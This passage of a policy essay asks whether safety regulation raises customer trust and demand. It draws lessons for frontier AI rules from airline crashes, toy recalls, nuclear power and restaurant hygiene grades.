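Even perfectly informed passengers would not pay much more to fly on a safer airline. In Savage's model, a passenger chooses the safer airline if the extra fare is less than the reduction in risk times the value of avoiding a crash. Suppose one airline has one fatal accident in every 10 million flights, its rival has two, and a passenger values avoiding a fatal crash at $10 million. The safer flight is then worth one extra dollar. Where minimum standards have already made the danger tiny, a company can win little extra demand by being safer. The same arithmetic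 applies to a customer's share of the risk from an AI catastrophe, however large the danger to society as a whole.

Airlines have also lost few customers after crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand after accidents with what they would otherwise have expected. They found little or no effect before 1978, when Congress stopped regulating fares and routes, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Airlines' share prices fell after a crash, but by very little compared with the harm to everyone involved. Fear of losing passengers therefore gives an airline much less reason to prevent crashes than the damage would justify. This supports having safety rules, but it weakens the case that the rules pay for themselves by preventing a collapse in demand.

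Passengers may have stayed calm because they trusted the regulator to fix whatever had gone wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes tested that trust. They killed 346 people within five months in 2018 and 2019, and it emerged that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees. For a time, foreign governments no longer considered FAA certification enough. China grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and European regulators later insisted on reviewing it themselves.

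While the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded, Travel Weekly reported a survey of 2,000 Americans in which 70 percent said they would hesitate to book a flight on one. Forty percent said they would take a more expensive flight to avoid the plane, and only 14 percent said they would fly on it within six months of its return.

Most passengers seem to have been willing to fly on the Boeing 737 MAX despite its crashes. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, and United Airlines offered passengers a free switch to another flight. United soon withdrew the offer because so few people had used it, according to TravelGumbo's *Flyers OK with 737 MAX*. *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, an MIT thesis written before the plane's return, looked at bookings on two routes and found no statistically significant avoidance.

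These data cover only two routes, and in early 2021 the pandemic was keeping the most nervous travellers at home. Price cuts can also hide avoidance. INFORMS (2020) points out that if people shun a flight, airlines' pricing software lowers the fare until other people fill the seats, so the airline loses revenue but the plane looks as full as usual. Revenue from the period of the grounding is also hard to interpret, because the airlines were short of planes. Divakaruni and Navarro Sarmiento (2024), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, found that Southwest's fares rose by an average of 1.7 percent on routes where it had used the MAX.

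The long inspection reassured some people. One traveller told Fortune (2020) that after so much scrutiny the MAX had "got to be safer than other planes". This fits the claim that safety rules build trust, although others may have forgotten the crashes or never checked which plane they had booked. Passengers had also regained their willingness to fly on the DC-10, which had an alarming history of accidents. One crashed in Iowa in July 1989, and INFORMS reports that resistance to flying on DC-10s had almost vanished by the end of that year, too soon for any new rule to have caused the recovery.

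In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Searches that excluded the MAX 9 on the travel site Kayak then rose 15-fold, according to AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. The share of searches excluding the plane may still have been small. If it had been one in 1,000 before, it would have risen to 1.5 percent.

Evidence that safety regulation made air travel grow is hard to find. American aviation companies asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought the public would not fly without them, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. Passenger numbers then rose quickly. But the government was also paying airlines to carry mail, aircraft were improving, and in 1927 Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic made flying fashionable.

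The later growth had more to do with competition. The Cato Institute calculates that by 1988 Americans were flying 41 percent more than the trend before deregulation would have predicted. Congress had deregulated fares and routes but kept the safety rules, so the extra travel most likely came from cheaper and more frequent flights. Cheap tickets might have attracted far fewer people if planes had crashed as often as they did in the 1920s. Safety rules may therefore have been necessary for the growth, but nobody has measured how much of it they caused.

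### One toymaker's recall, another's lost sales

In 2007 American toymakers recalled millions of toys, mostly because of lead in products made in China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found that the recalls also hurt manufacturers that had recalled nothing. Their sales of toys for infants and preschool children that Christmas were about 25 percent lower than in earlier years.

Parents seem to have judged toys more by type than by maker. When a company recalled one type of toy, sales of its other types did not fall disproportionately. If customers treated AI the same way, an accident with one developer's agents would hurt every developer's agents more than it hurt that developer's ordinary chatbot.

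A careful toymaker would therefore have gained from a rule that forced its competitors to test for lead. The fall in sales supports the shared-reputation argument from the economic models. The size of the loss also suggests that preventing a scandal can be worth more than winning new customers after one. But some of the fall may have had other causes, since the American economy was entering a recession that Christmas.

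Congress passed a law in 2008 that tightened limits on lead and required independent testing of children's products. The recession makes it very hard to tell whether the law brought parents back as customers. Small workshops complained that testing could cost more than they earned from a toy.

Airline passengers and toy buyers reacted very differently, perhaps because parents could easily choose other presents, while someone who needs to cross the country the same day has no good substitute for a plane. Companies that already run their software on AI agents are becoming more like airline passengers, while a family deciding whether to let a child talk to a chatbot can still easily choose something else.

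### Nuclear power

Few industries have had stricter safety rules than nuclear power. Opponents of AI regulation can reasonably cite it as a case where safety requirements increased and costs rose, but the public stayed afraid.

American utilities had begun to turn away from new reactors before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Electricity use was growing more slowly than they had expected, borrowing had become expensive, and building costs were already climbing. The accident hastened the industry's decline, and regulators then demanded many changes to plants that were running or half built. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and the accident.

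Researchers still dispute how much of the rising cost was due to safety rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) analysed the construction costs of American nuclear plants and found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. By their estimate, safety regulation caused only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, which hold in radiation after an accident. But safety rules can also raise indirect expenses. If a regulator changes a requirement when a plant is half built, crews stand idle and engineers redo their drawings, and much of that cost is recorded as labour and supervision.

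South Korea also regulates its reactors, and Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that building them there became cheaper over time. Korean companies repeatedly built similar designs, whereas American utilities kept changing theirs. The figures leave out interest during construction, so they understate the cost of delay. Still, stable rules and repeated designs appear to matter at least as much as strictness. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a safety test that took a year to agree on could be out of date before anyone used it.

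Accidents abroad have hurt nuclear power more than accidents at home usually hurt airlines. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its plants. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan led Germany to close eight reactors within months and the last three in 2023, although the German operators had complied with their country's rules and no German plant had suffered a comparable accident.

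Americans reacted much less to Fukushima. In Gallup's polls, 57 percent favoured nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later. Support then fell to 44 percent in 2016, when natural gas was cheap, and recovered to about 60 percent by 2025. Neither accidents nor new safety rules explain those swings well. People seem to favour nuclear power more when they are worried about energy.

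Formal compliance did not prevent Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that Japanese nuclear governance before 2011 had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts behind formal procedures. Japan then set up a new regulator with much stricter standards, but by the end of 2024 utilities had restarted only 14 of the 54 reactors it had before the disaster, partly because local governments and courts held them back. This suggests that trust in a regulator is harder to rebuild than to lose, at least when the previous regulator had approved the plant that failed.

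Kierans and colleagues cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers which indicate that a nuclear operator with well-documented safety management can reduce its legal liability and get insurance and loans more easily. For an AI developer, these benefits may be a more realistic return than public gratitude, because insurers and lenders read the documents that ordinary customers ignore, though nobody has yet estimated their value. The United States also capped nuclear operators' liability in 1957, so part of the industry's access to insurance came from government help rather than trust.

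### When safety rules raised demand

The A-grade restaurants in Los Angeles are the clearest case of a safety rule that brought customers to the businesses that did well under it. Diners could see the grade when choosing where to eat, and could easily go next door if the grade there was better. The 1891 meat stamp was valuable because foreign governments could turn away a whole shipload, and it lost much of its value in Germany when the German government stopped accepting it. A stamp or grade also has to cost a business less than the extra business it brings in. Taxpayers covered that cost for the meat packers, and inspectors were already visiting the restaurants.

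Buyers also had to be holding back because of safety concerns. A utility that does not need more electricity will not buy a reactor because it is safer, and a traveller who already assumes that every plane is safe will not fly more because of another inspection.

The effect of safety laws on public trust is hard to measure in all these industries, because governments usually pass such laws just after a scandal, when sales are unusually low. Suppose a scandal cuts an industry's sales from 100 to 80, and half of the loss would come back within a year as people forget. Sales would then rise to 90, and a law passed at the low point would appear to have raised them by 12.5 percent even if it did nothing. The timing of rules can also make them look harmful. Governments regulate nuclear power strictly because people fear it, so its unpopularity does not show that strict rules frighten people.

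The choice of industries also matters. Supporters of AI regulation tend to cite aviation and food, which people wanted enough to forgive a great deal, while opponents tend to cite nuclear power. Passenger airships rarely come up, though they never recovered from the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937, and safety rules could not have helped them much once aeroplanes were faster. Kierans and colleagues write that strict documentation requirements for aircraft software have enabled innovation in aviation. That may be true, but the growth of a regulated industry is weak evidence for it without a similar unregulated industry for comparison.

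America's frontier AI laws meet few of the conditions that helped restaurants and meatpackers. A hospital choosing between two models has no grades to compare, and a foreign government does not have to accept an American audit. A certificate for a particular use, such as drafting medical notes, would be closer to the grade card in a restaurant window, especially if hospitals' insurers required it before covering the software.
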